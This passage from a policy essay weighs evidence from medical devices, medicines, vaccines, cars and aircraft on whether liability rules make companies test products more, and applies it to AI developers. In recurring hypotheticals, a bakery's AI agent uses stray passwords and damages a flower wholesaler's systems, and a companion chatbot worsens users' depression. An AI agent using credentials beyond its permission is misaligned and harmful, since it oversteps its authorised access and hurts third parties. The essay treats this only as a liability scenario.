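Device makers themselves are a closer parallel to a developer that is liable for its own model. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 large device companies from 1995 to 2020. They recorded, year by year, whether each company applied to the FDA to sell a new device in each of about 2,000 narrow product categories. Over the same period, 16 of the companies faced 215,483 claims, which the federal courts grouped into 37 mass proceedings.

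In a category where a company faced mass litigation, it had a 37% chance of applying in a year without litigation. That chance fell by about 40% during the litigation, which lasted about seven years on average. Competitors in the same category also applied less often, but their decline was smaller. The sued companies didn't slow down in other categories. Their applications recovered by about the second year after the litigation ended, and their patenting didn't fall at all.

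Companies may hold back new devices because a claimant's lawyer can use a redesign as evidence against them. The rule that keeps later fixes out of evidence varies between states, and lawyers can find ways around it. The timing fits this explanation, since applications fell soon after the lawsuits began and stayed low until they ended, whether that took three years or ten. If companies had only needed time to invent something safer, applications from those in long lawsuits should have recovered before the lawsuits ended. An AI developer facing a lawsuit over its agent might also hesitate to release a visibly more cautious version, but a company that updates its models every few weeks can't easily stop releasing updates for seven years.

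A dangerous device could cause both the lawsuits and the pause in new products, so Galasso and Luo used two events that changed the number of lawsuits for reasons largely unrelated to any company's plans.

In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court applied pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, to medical devices with premarket approval. It held that these devices are exempt from state liability claims over features the FDA has reviewed, usually the design. Devices that had only shown equivalence to an older product remained exposed to such claims. Pre-emption is thus a strong safe harbour, which makers earn by testing a device to the FDA's satisfaction before selling it.

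After 2008, the annual chance of litigation over approved devices fell by about three percentage points relative to risky devices in the other group. The remaining lawsuits over approved devices were also no longer associated with fewer new products, perhaps because they concerned manufacturing faults, which have less bearing on the next design. Galasso and Luo didn't examine whether makers of exempt devices became less careful, the question that matters most to a legislator considering a safe harbour for AI.

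The other event was an administrative shortcut that the FDA allowed between 1999 and 2019. Makers of certain devices could submit some reports of malfunctions and injuries as quarterly summaries, which the FDA kept in an unpublished database. About 5.8 million reports went into that database, compared with 8.2 million in the public one. An extra 1,000 public reports raised a company's chance of facing litigation over a product in a given year by about 0.4 percentage points, while extra unpublished reports made no difference.

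Both events confirm that litigation reduces new product launches, but they don't reliably show by how much. The estimates imply that litigation lowers the chance of an application by 109 to 353 percentage points, which is impossible. *Riegel* may also have affected launches directly, since even a company that has never been sued has more reason to launch a risky device if it expects immunity. The 40% figure from the simpler comparison is more believable, though it may be somewhat high, because the estimated fall shrinks from about 16 percentage points to 10 with the strictest controls for trends in each company's technologies.

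The hidden reports also matter for the design of liability rules, because American lawyers found device cases by searching the public reports. A presumption will put less pressure on AI companies if their incident reports go only to a regulator that keeps them confidential.

### Whether the new devices were safer

The best measure of safety would be the number of injuries per use, but nobody had data on how often doctors used each device. Galasso and Luo instead calculated what share of the reports about each company's new devices involved an injury or death and not just a malfunction. Compared with devices introduced before litigation, this share was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during it and 47 points lower for those introduced afterwards. The number of serious reports fell too.

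This is encouraging but not conclusive. If doctors used the new devices less often, or avoided them for the sickest patients, serious reports would fall even if the devices were no safer.

Galasso and Luo also searched the titles and abstracts of 114,000 device patents for words such as "safe", "error" and "failure", and classified 6.6% of the patents as related to safety. During litigation, the safety-related share of a company's patents in the affected field rose by 1.7 percentage points, and fell back afterwards. A patent that mentions failures may not prevent them, but this measure doesn't depend on how often doctors use a device, and it also suggests that companies paid more attention to safety during litigation.

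Safer devices could result from more testing, better design or a decision to drop the riskiest projects, and these figures don't distinguish among the three. They also describe companies that already face lawsuits, whereas a presumption would mostly work earlier, by changing what companies expect to happen if they cause harm. Expected liability may have a different effect from existing lawsuits. Viscusi and Moore found that across American industries in the 1980s, companies with higher liability insurance costs generally spent more on research.

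### Caps on damages

Changes in state law offer another way to study expected liability. Many American states have capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduces what a doctor can expect to lose in a malpractice case. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) compared device patents by inventors in states with and without these caps between 1985 and 2005, when 25 states introduced or removed one.

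Medical device patenting was about 14% lower when a cap on damages was in force, or about four fewer patents a year in a typical state with 28. If fear of liability held back invention, patenting should have been higher under a cap. The drop was large in surgery and orthopaedics, where about one doctor in five faces a malpractice claim each year, and negligible in dentistry and optics, where claims are rare.

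Their explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that reduce the risk of a bad outcome, and that a cap weakens this demand. If so, making the users of a product liable can encourage its makers to improve it. This gives some support to Senator Lummis's argument for holding professionals responsible for the AI they use.

One result doesn't fit this explanation very well. Device companies sell nationally, so weaker demand in one state should also discourage inventors elsewhere, but caps in other states had no measurable effect. The fall was concentrated in patents with a practising doctor among the inventors. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits may do less inventing themselves, and frontier models don't have inventors of that kind among their users. The researchers counted device patents of all kinds, so they couldn't tell whether the missing inventions would have made treatment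 safer.

### A radiation scare

The study of radiation scanners counts risk-reducing inventions separately. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans, after staff changed the settings on a CT scanner. *The New York Times* later published more than 20 articles about medical radiation. The FDA concluded that the manufacturers had broken no rules and that their scanners wouldn't have caused overdoses if hospitals had followed the specifications.

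Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared eight patent categories for inventions that limit or monitor radiation with 132 categories for other features of the same equipment. After the scandal, patents in the risk-reducing categories rose by about 110% relative to the others. Part of this increase could reflect companies moving engineers from other features to risk reduction. Most comparisons with more distant technologies, such as ultrasound and implants, gave increases of 56% to 87%. A comparison of scanners with implants that left out every company working on both gave an increase of 36%.

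Manufacturers added dose alerts and safer default procedures. They also revived a long-neglected way of constructing images that needed much less radiation but was slower and gave poorer pictures. The manufacturers made their scanners harder to misuse even though the hospital had caused the accident by changing the settings. An AI developer could respond to a customer's careless instructions in a similar way.

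None of this followed from a change in liability law. Hospitals and patients had learned that the machines put them at risk, and they wanted safer ones. The FDA had also asked the industry for improvements and took longer to clear new scanners, so regulation may explain part of the increase.

This kind of demand wouldn't protect the flower wholesaler. In *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023), Galasso and Luo point out that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and in how well they protect the maker from lawsuits. Liability would have to provide most of the incentive for a feature that mainly protects outsiders, such as a block on stray passwords.

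### Defective groups and copies of one model

European law has a rule for devices that is closer to a presumption, which the EU's Court of Justice set out in *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13) in 2015. A pacemaker manufacturer that later became part of Boston Scientific had found in its quality checks that a seal could deteriorate and drain the battery early. In 2005 it advised doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers and offered new ones free of charge. German health insurers then sued for the cost of the operations. They couldn't show that the patients' own pacemakers had been faulty, because no expert had examined them before they were discarded.

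The Court held that if products in the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat any one of them as defective without proof that it had the fault. It reasoned that patients depend on pacemakers for their lives and are entitled to expect a very high level of safety, so an abnormal risk of failure across the group is enough. It also counted the replacement operations as damage if they were necessary to remove the danger. The case also concerned defibrillators with a switch that could stick. Doctors could turn that switch off, so the Court left German judges to decide whether surgery had been necessary.

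The new product liability directive keeps a version of this rule in its recitals. Courts may find a product such as a life-sustaining medical device defective if it belongs to the same series as one "already proven to be defective". This seems narrower than the 2015 judgment, which didn't require proof that any particular pacemaker had failed.

Pacemakers of the same design can differ in the quality of their seals, but copies of an AI model are identical. A test on any copy is evidence about all of them, so the wholesaler's expert wouldn't need to test the copy the bakery used. The model's behavior still varies with the task, the settings and chance, so the closest equivalent to the failure rate of a group of devices is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves.

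Suppose the bakery's model uses stray passwords in 3 of every 1,000 office tasks, while comparable models do so in 1 of every 10,000. A court that followed *Boston Scientific* could treat the thirtyfold difference as the defect, without working out why the agent acted as it did that weekend. The claimant would still have to prove that the misuse caused the loss. This rule would encourage developers to measure how often their models fail, because a developer that doesn't know its model's failure rate can't tell whether it is abnormal. The rule would not address failures that are equally common in every developer's models.

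A judge could easily decline to apply the rule to an office assistant, since nobody's life depends on one. There would be much more reason to apply it to a model that controls an insulin pump. The court would also have to decide which models belong to the same series. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, so a failure that is common in one might be rare in the other.

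One finding of a defect could apply to every user of an AI model. The developer's replacement costs would usually be small, because updating a hosted model doesn't require surgery as replacing an implant does, but it could face many injury claims at once. This makes missing a serious flaw before release more expensive for the developer.

The pacemaker case also shows that looking for faults can expose a manufacturer to liability. The manufacturer found the problem through its own checks, and the insurers based their case on its warning to doctors. If it had kept quiet, it would have avoided paying for those operations, but it might have faced much larger claims from patients whose pacemakers stopped.

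## Evidence from medicines and vaccines

The closest precedent for an AI liability presumption is a German rule about medicines. Since August 2002, section 84 of Germany's Medicines Act has presumed that a drug caused a patient's injury if the drug was capable of causing that injury. The Act already made drug companies strictly liable for harmful effects that go beyond what medical science considers acceptable, and Germany excludes the development risks defence for medicines. German patients therefore have most of the legal protections that supporters of presumptions want for people harmed by AI.

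### How the German presumption works

The patient first has to show a concrete possibility that the drug caused the injury, not just that it can cause such injuries in general. The court looks at the dose, the length of treatment, the timing, the type of injury and the patient's health. Unproven hypotheses don't count, according to a Munich appeal court's decision on a Covid vaccine (OLG München, *Kausalitätsvermutung und Darlegungslast bei Arzneimittelschäden nach § 84 Abs. 2 AMG*, 2025).

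The company can rebut the presumption by proving that the drug did not cause the injury. It can avoid the presumption much more easily by showing a concrete possibility that something else was capable of causing the injury. Other medicines the patient took generally don't count as "something else", according to an English translation of the Act, *Liability for damages caused by medicinal products*. Otherwise two drug companies could escape liability by blaming each other.

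Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, applied these rules in *Arzneimittelhaftung* (2013). A man of about 70 had a stroke in January 2004 after months on Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew later that year because of health risks. The court's expert thought it sufficiently likely that Vioxx had contributed. But the man also had diabetes and, at least at times, raised blood fats, and the expert said his risk factors could have caused the stroke by themselves. This ruled out the presumption, and he lost. In *Arzneimittelhaftung* (2010), a 73-year-old who had a heart attack while shovelling snow couldn't use the presumption because his injury predated it, and he also lost.

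The man with the stroke objected that the presumption would be useless if any risk factor could defeat it. The Bundesgerichtshof conceded that the presumption would probably have no effect in many cases and had improved patients' position only slightly. But the court said the presumption is easy to defeat because it is easy to trigger, and that the legislature had chosen this as a political compromise.

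The compromise is a poor way to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a stroke. Among 1,000 patients who already have risk factors, strokes rise from 100 to 200, and among 1,000 healthy patients they rise from 5 to 10, so the drug causes 105 strokes. The presumption covers at most the 10 healthy patients who have strokes, so the company might pay for 10 strokes and leave nearly all of the harm uncompensated. A trial that could have prevented the harm then looks like a bad investment.

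A companion chatbot that worsens its users' depression would raise the same difficulty, because the users it harms most are likely to have been depressed already. The flower wholesaler would do better under a rule like this, but it would hardly need a presumption of causation because it has the control system's record of the shutdown.

Americans who sued over Vioxx had no comparable statutory presumption. Merck won most of the cases that went to trial, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the rest. German courts were still rejecting claims. Claims Journal (2006) reported that a Berlin court had rejected two Vioxx claims in a week. American claimants had juries, extensive access to Merck's documents and lawyers who worked for a share of the winnings. These seem to have put far more pressure on Merck than the German presumption did.

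Nobody seems to have measured whether the 2002 reform changed the number of claims, clinical trials or drug launches in Germany. A large effect on trials would be surprising, given how the courts have applied the reform. Drug companies also run trials for the world market, and German law is a small part of what they have to consider.

### Access to the company's data

The same reform gave patients a right to information under section 84a. A patient can ask the company for what it knows about a drug's effects, side effects and suspected cases, and for other findings that bear on whether the drug's harmful effects are acceptable. Like the disclosure orders in the EU's new directive, this right covers what a company knows and doesn't oblige it to find out more.

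The man with the stroke didn't get this information either. The Bundesgerichtshof reasoned that even if Merck's data showed that Vioxx raised the risk of strokes, they could not rule out his diabetes as the cause. The case therefore ended without anyone having to examine how well Merck had tested the drug.

The same court has since made the information easier to get. In March 2026 it ruled for a woman who said a Covid vaccine had made her deaf in one ear, and sent her case back because the appeal court had set too strict a standard, according to osna.fm's *German Supreme Court Overturns Vaccine Damage Ruling*. A link between a vaccine and an injury can now be plausible even if more factors count against it than for it, according to Brussels Signal's *German court reopens BioNTech Covid vaccine damages case* (2026). In April, an appeal court in Hamm relied on the March ruling to reopen a claim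 for €150,000 against the vaccine maker BioNTech.

Claimants still have to document their illness. OLG München applied the new standard in *Auskunftsanspruch nach § 84a AMG* (2026) and found a claimant's case insufficient so far, partly because the medical records were out of order, hard to read and in places upside down.

Manufacturers can also benefit from a presumption. LG Deggendorf's *Kein Schmerzensgeld wegen behaupteter Impfschäden durch "Comirnaty"* (2025), a regional court's judgment, holds that a vaccine's benefits are presumed to outweigh its risks for as long as its EU approval stands. A patient could therefore win on causation and still lose because the side effect was acceptable. How far this presumption extends is unsettled. According to Apotheke Adhoc's *Rechtsschutz bei möglichen Corona-Impfschäden*, the Bundesgerichtshof held that a legal expenses insurer could not refuse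 to fund a vaccine claim on the grounds that the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks.

The presumption also does not cover drugs that are still being tested. A Frankfurt court refused to apply it to an unapproved drug in a clinical trial, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). An AI rule modelled on this presumption would not have covered the unreleased prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

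### Inference without scientific proof

The EU's Court of Justice has considered how far judges can go without a statutory presumption. A Frenchman, Mr W, had three hepatitis B vaccine injections between late 1998 and mid-1999. He fell ill in August 1999, and doctors diagnosed multiple sclerosis in 2000. He and his family sued the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, in 2006. They won in the first court, and the case then went back and forth between French appeal courts until the highest one asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

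The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017) allows judges to infer both a defect and causation from "serious, specific and consistent evidence", even if medical research has not established a link. Such evidence could include a short time between vaccination and illness, no family history of the disease, and a significant number of reports of similar cases. Together, the evidence must make a defect in the vaccine the most plausible explanation for the illness. The Court reasoned that requiring scientific certainty would often make it impossible for claimants to win.

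But the Court also barred member states from treating causation as proven whenever a fixed set of facts is shown, because this would undermine the 1985 directive's rule that the injured person bears the burden of proof. The 2024 directive keeps that rule but adds presumptions that the manufacturer can rebut.

Smillie, Eccleston-Turner and Cooper (2017), in *C-621/15*, accuse the Court of misdescribing the science. The Court said that research neither confirmed nor ruled out a link between the vaccine and multiple sclerosis, whereas the vast majority of studies supported the view that there was none. The evidence in Mr W's favour was also weaker than it sounds. The Paris appeal court had noted that 92% to 95% of people with multiple sclerosis have no family history of it, so the lack of one is very little evidence that a vaccine was the cause. The disease also probably begins months or years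 before the first symptoms, so their appearance soon after an injection is weaker evidence that the vaccine caused it. In October 2017 France's highest court let the Paris ruling against the family stand.

How judges weigh evidence of causation affects what a company gains from research. A large study that finds no link is an excellent defence if the court gives it more weight than the fact that the injury came soon after the dose. If the claimant can win on timing alone, the study is worth less to the company. Similarly, 50,000 clean test runs are worth less to an AI developer if a claimant can win by showing only that something went wrong shortly after the agent logged in.

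### American vaccine lawsuits

In the 1980s American parents sued over DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for brain damage in their children. The US Supreme Court later recounted the episode in *Bruesewitz v Wyeth* (2011). Manufacturers faced nine product liability suits over DTP between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

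The price of a dose rose from well under a dollar in the early 1980s to more than $11 in 1986. *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning, 1994) attributes most of the increase to liability.

More testing could not have solved the manufacturers' problem, because the vaccine probably hadn't caused most of the brain damage. In 2006 researchers led by the neurologist Samuel Berkovic examined 14 patients whose epilepsy and brain damage had been blamed on whooping cough vaccination, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. A presumption of causation would have made the manufacturers pay in many such cases.

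Lawyers had a reasonable argument that manufacturers could have made a safer whooping cough vaccine. Japan had used a purer one with fewer side effects since 1981. In *Toner v Lederle*, a jury awarded $1.13 million to a paralysed boy after finding Lederle negligent for not developing a safer vaccine. The United States approved the purer type for infants in 1996, long after Congress had protected manufacturers from most lawsuits, so it is hard to say whether liability sped up the change.

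Congress passed that protection in 1986, and it took effect in 1988. People injured by the main childhood vaccines must first apply to a federal compensation scheme. The scheme has a presumption of its own, based on a table of injuries and time limits. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, for example, the scheme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The three approaches differ in who pays as well as in what the injured person has to show:

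| Approach | What the injured person shows | What defeats the claim on causation | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany's section 84 | A concrete possibility that the drug caused the injury | A concrete possibility that something else did | The manufacturer |
| The *Sanofi Pasteur* judgment | Serious, specific and consistent evidence | A more plausible explanation | The manufacturer |
| The US vaccine scheme | A listed injury within the listed time | Proof that something else caused it | A fund financed by a tax on each dose |

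The American presumption is the most generous to injured people, but it does nothing to make manufacturers test more. The tax was originally $4.56 for a dose of DTP and 6 cents for a version without the whooping cough component, so it reflected the risk of each type of vaccine. But a company that made a safer DTP vaccine paid the same tax as its competitors. An AI compensation fund that charged every developer the same amount per user would have the same weakness.

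In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that the 1986 Act rules out all lawsuits over the design of the vaccines it covers. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would make sure manufacturers updated their designs as the science advanced. The majority thought federal agencies could do this, and pointed out that the Act requires the government to promote safer vaccines.

### Liability protection and clinical trials

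*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) measured how companies responded to three policies that made vaccines more profitable: the 1986 liability protection, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, would cover flu vaccinations. For each disease, Finkelstein counted how many new vaccines entered clinical trials before and after the policy, and compared the change with the trend for diseases the policies didn't affect.

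The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new trials. Finkelstein estimated that each extra dollar of expected annual revenue from vaccines against a disease led companies to spend about 6 cents more a year on research and development. There was no sign of an increase in patents or laboratory research before the trial stage, so companies were mostly running trials of vaccines they already knew how to make.

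The additional trials show that companies tried to bring more vaccines to market, because every new vaccine needs trials by law. They don't show whether companies with less liability tested each vaccine more or better. The 2.5-fold figure also combines the effect of liability protection with that of two policies that increased sales. It is better evidence about the fourth possible response to liability, fewer releases, than about the other three.

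### Approval as a defence

Michigan gave drug companies more protection from liability than any other state. Under a 1995 law, a company was not liable for a drug that the FDA had approved and that complied with the approval, unless the company had bribed officials or withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the FDA's decision. Michigan repealed this protection in 2023.

Michigan's drug liability law is of little use for measuring how liability affects testing. Companies don't test drugs separately for Michigan, and the state has about 3% of the American population, so even complete immunity there would barely change the return on a clinical trial. An effect on testing would therefore be surprising, and no study seems to have found one.

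The US Supreme Court refused to create similar protection nationwide in *Wyeth v Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it enter an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out that method of injection. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that federal approval overrode her claim under state law. The Court disagreed because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA approval.

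The majority also argued that lawsuits could uncover unknown dangers and give companies a reason to disclose risks promptly. It reasoned that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers knew more about their own products, especially after launch. This is a good argument for liability after release, when no regulator requires a company to look for risks as hard as it did before. The Court had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *Riegel*, which exempted medical devices with premarket approval.

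In *PLIVA v Mensing* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that makers of generic drugs are not liable for inadequate warnings, because federal law requires them to copy the original label. Liability thus depends on whether the company could have changed the label, and a developer that hosts its own model can change the model at any time.

In *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA*, Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) examined what liability adds when a regulator already sets the level of safety. They concluded that if the regulator requires more safety than companies would otherwise provide, liability raises prices without making products safer, and exempting companies from it can leave society better off.

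The earlier example with three levels of testing shows why. If a regulator requires thorough testing, the developer spends $25 million on tests regardless of the claimants' chance of collecting damages. Raising that chance from 25% to 80% adds $11 million in expected damages, which prevents no harm but can be enough to stop a release. But if the regulator requires only basic testing, an exemption has the same effect as the certificate for basic testing, and the developer does no further testing.

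Philipson and colleagues found that after the 1986 vaccine law took effect, the prices of protected vaccines fell and safety did not get worse. This supports their theory, but the test is fairly weak. Manufacturers had little reason to make old, licensed vaccines worse, and any loss of safety from neglecting better designs might take decades to show.

### Drug makers and frontier developers

All of this is weak evidence about how liability affects testing, because the law already requires trials. As with the riskiest medical devices, liability can only affect what a company does beyond the regulator's requirements, such as running a larger trial or studying patients after launch, and none of these studies measured that extra testing. They found effects on prices, the number of manufacturers and the number of new products companies developed, as one would expect if regulators had already fixed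 the amount of testing.

Neither the United States nor the EU requires a regulator to approve a frontier model before release, so liability could improve or worsen testing much more in AI than in medicine. Philipson and colleagues' argument for exempting approved products from liability fails without a demanding regulator, as does the argument for giving AI developers the same protection as vaccine makers.

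Extra testing also costs an AI developer much less than it costs a drug company. A clinical trial with 3,000 patients has a 26% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that strikes 1 patient in 10,000. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 patients, which would cost $1.2 billion at $40,000 each. Running 30,000 simulated office tasks at 10 cents each would cost $3,000. A threat of damages too small to justify the larger drug trial could therefore still justify the simulations.

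Testing a model in a simulated office shows how it behaves there, but not how it affects people, which is what a drug trial measures. Even thousands of runs without a failure can't establish whether a companion chatbot leaves lonely users worse off. A developer could test this much as a drug company would, by giving randomly chosen users a more cautious version and following both groups for a year. No regulator requires this, and under a rule like section 84 the developer could often avoid paying damages by pointing to the users' earlier illnesses.

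The vaccine makers' withdrawal suggests that liability could also lead developers to withdraw AI products that, like the DTP vaccine at less than a dollar a dose, earn little and attract serious claims. It is weaker evidence about a developer's main model, which earns far more and which the developer can modify. Congress also had a special reason to keep vaccine makers in business, because vaccination also protects unvaccinated people.

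## Evidence from cars, aircraft and comparisons across industries

American carmakers resemble frontier developers more than drug companies do, because they don't need a regulator's approval before selling a new car. They certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards and decide how much further to test it.

### The Ford Pinto

Ford put the Pinto on sale in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. Crash tests on prototypes had shown that a rear impact at 21 miles an hour could puncture the tank. According to the appeal court in *Grimshaw v Ford* (1981), changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected the tank at 34 to 38 miles an hour. In 1972 another car hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a California freeway. The driver died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. In February 1978 a jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages,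 which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

By then Ford had already changed the design, because a stricter federal fuel-tank standard applied to 1977 models. In June 1978 it also recalled about 1.5 million older cars. The recall came four months after the verdict, but only a month after the federal regulator provisionally found the cars defective, and less than a year after a magazine exposé.

The Pinto is one of five cases that John Graham examined in *The Liability Maze* (1991). The others were transmissions in Ford vehicles, the Jeep CJ's roll bar, airbags and seat belts, and all-terrain vehicles. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, report Graham's finding that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. He judged that these and other pressures would eventually have produced all the improvements without liability.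 But Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, point out that Graham also thought liability had contributed to most of the improvements and had sometimes made them happen sooner. Making a fix a year or two earlier can save many lives.

Polinsky and Shavell take the recall as a sign that fear of lawsuits was not Ford's main motive, because a recall could look like an admission of guilt. This is not very convincing, since after the Grimshaw verdict, leaving a known fault in 1.5 million cars might have cost Ford more in punitive damages than admitting it.

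Ford had run the important crash test before releasing the car and sold it anyway. More testing would not have helped Grimshaw unless Ford had acted on the results. The crash tests were also some of the best evidence against the company, so a carmaker's lawyers could have concluded from the case either that it should fix the problems its tests reveal or that it should run fewer tests.

### Accident statistics and what managers say

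Graham also looked for an effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988 and found essentially none. The test was crude. Goldberg and Zipursky note that it measured liability by the number of reported court cases about how well cars protect people in crashes, and counted deaths but not injuries. Later researchers had trouble measuring liability too. Garber and Adams (1998) studied trial verdicts on cars partly because companies often settle confidentially, leaving verdicts as one of the few outcomes outsiders can document.

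Managers describe a stronger effect. Goldberg and Zipursky cite interviews that George Eads and Peter Reuter conducted with executives of large companies in the early 1980s. The executives said liability influenced their design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, but often gave them no clear direction. Polinsky and Shavell set such evidence aside because it doesn't measure accidents. The interviews are more useful for a question about testing, because design decisions are closer to testing than national accident rates are.

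Managers can also misjudge the law. Castaing, who ran vehicle engineering at Chrysler, tells in *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice* of a woman who locked herself in a car boot to commit suicide, changed her mind and spent nine days there. In this account, a jury found the carmaker negligent for not fitting a release inside the boot, and an appeal court agreed. The details closely match *Daniell v Ford* (1984), but in that case a federal judge in New Mexico threw out the claim before trial. Managers who believe such stories may take precautions that the law doesn't require, and AI developers may do the same while there are so few judgments against which to check their beliefs.

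### An unexplained explosion

A recent Florida case shows the effect an inference of defect can have when the cause of an accident is unknown. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, describes a Ford Mustang that exploded in 2017, severely burning its owner and costing him his hands. Another company had fitted the car with a supercharger before a Ford dealership sold it. The owner first said he had been asleep in the car with the engine idling, and later that he had been driving. Experts never established the cause, although one theory was leaking brake fluid.

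Under the Cassisi inference, a 1981 Florida version of the malfunction doctrine, a jury may presume that a product was defective when sold if it malfunctions in normal use and injures someone. In a case against Ford, the jury awarded $103 million. Ford argued that there was no evidence of a defect and that the jury should never have heard about the inference, but an appeal court upheld the award in July 2026. The judges mostly criticised Ford's arguments as insufficient and misleading, so the decision settles less about the scope of the rule than one might expect from the size of the award.

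This kind of liability gives engineers little guidance on what to test, because they can't tell which test would have caught a failure that nobody can identify. The clearest lesson for manufacturers is to install better recorders, so that they can show another cause next time. An AI developer would gain more from logs of what its agents do than from any particular test, as it would under a presumption of causation.

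### Tesla's Autopilot

The largest verdict so far over driver assistance also comes from Florida. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention, ran through a junction and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette University Law School (2025).

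The compensation covers Tesla's one-third share of a loss of about $130 million. Under the EU's new directive, the driver's share of the blame would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims. But punitive damages, which make up most of the total here, are rare in Europe.

Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside. Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In its own brief, the Chamber argues that the law should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. That would make industry custom a defence, which Learned Hand rejected in the case of the tugs without radios. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general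 of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The cut would reduce what Tesla owes from $243 million to about $170 million.

It is hard to find evidence that liability has changed how companies test driver-assistance systems before release. Tesla made its best-known safety change to Autopilot in December 2023, when it updated about two million cars to give inattentive drivers more warnings. The change followed an investigation by the federal regulator and came more than a year and a half before the verdict, which fits the pattern Graham found. By the time of the verdict, six years after the crash, Tesla had rewritten much of the software.

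Litigants still fight over test records. In another Florida case, the family of a 19-year-old woman who died in a crash says Tesla repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family has asked the judge for sanctions that would end the case. The EU has a milder remedy for failure to disclose, which is to presume that the product is defective.

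### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has divided the responsibility in advance. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers vehicles that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally, so it would not protect a driver who was supposed to be supervising Autopilot. It works alongside an earlier Act, from 2018, on compensation:

| Who | Responsibility while the car drives itself |
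| --- | --- |
| The authorised self-driving entity, usually the carmaker or software developer | Keeps the car up to the authorised standard, and faces fines or orders from the regulator if it fails |
| The person in the driving seat | Commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a light, but must take over when the car properly asks |
| A licensed operator | Oversees journeys in which nobody on board is in charge, such as robotaxi rides |
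| The car's insurer | Compensates victims first, then can try to recover the money from the maker |

The safety principles for authorisation must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. It can be a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator. The Act therefore relies mostly on authorisation to make companies test. In 2025 the government expected the full system to start in the second half of 2027, so there are no results yet.

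The 2018 Act offers an alternative to presumptions. A pedestrian doesn't have to prove a defect to get paid, and any dispute over the software is between two companies that can afford experts. If a similar rule covered AI agents, the flower wholesaler would claim from the bakery's insurer, which would decide whether to pursue the developer. But the insurer would still have to prove its case, so the rule would strengthen the developer's incentive to test only if insurers sued.

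### Small aircraft after 1994

Annual sales of new American small planes fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Planes can fly for decades, and crash victims could sue over any plane a company had ever built. Piper, a leading manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1991. In 1987 it had paid a $30 million insurance premium on sales of $75 million, according to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994).

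Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. For planes with fewer than 20 seats, it generally bars claims against the manufacturer once 18 years have passed since delivery to the first buyer. A replacement part has its own 18-year limit. Two of the exceptions matter for AI. A manufacturer loses the protection if it hid required safety information from the aviation regulator, and people who were not on board can still sue.

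Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to separate users' response to liability from manufacturers' response. The two are normally hard to separate because a change in liability affects both groups at the same time. A manufacturer can do very little about a plane's design when the plane turns 18, so if accidents change at that age, owners and pilots must be behaving differently.

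For example, suppose a crash costs $1 million and a $500 precaution lowers the chance of one by 1 in 1,000, which makes the precaution worth $1,000. If the manufacturer would pay 60% of the loss, the owner gains only $400 from the precaution and won't pay for it. Once the manufacturer is exempt from liability, the owner gains the full $1,000 and will pay for it.

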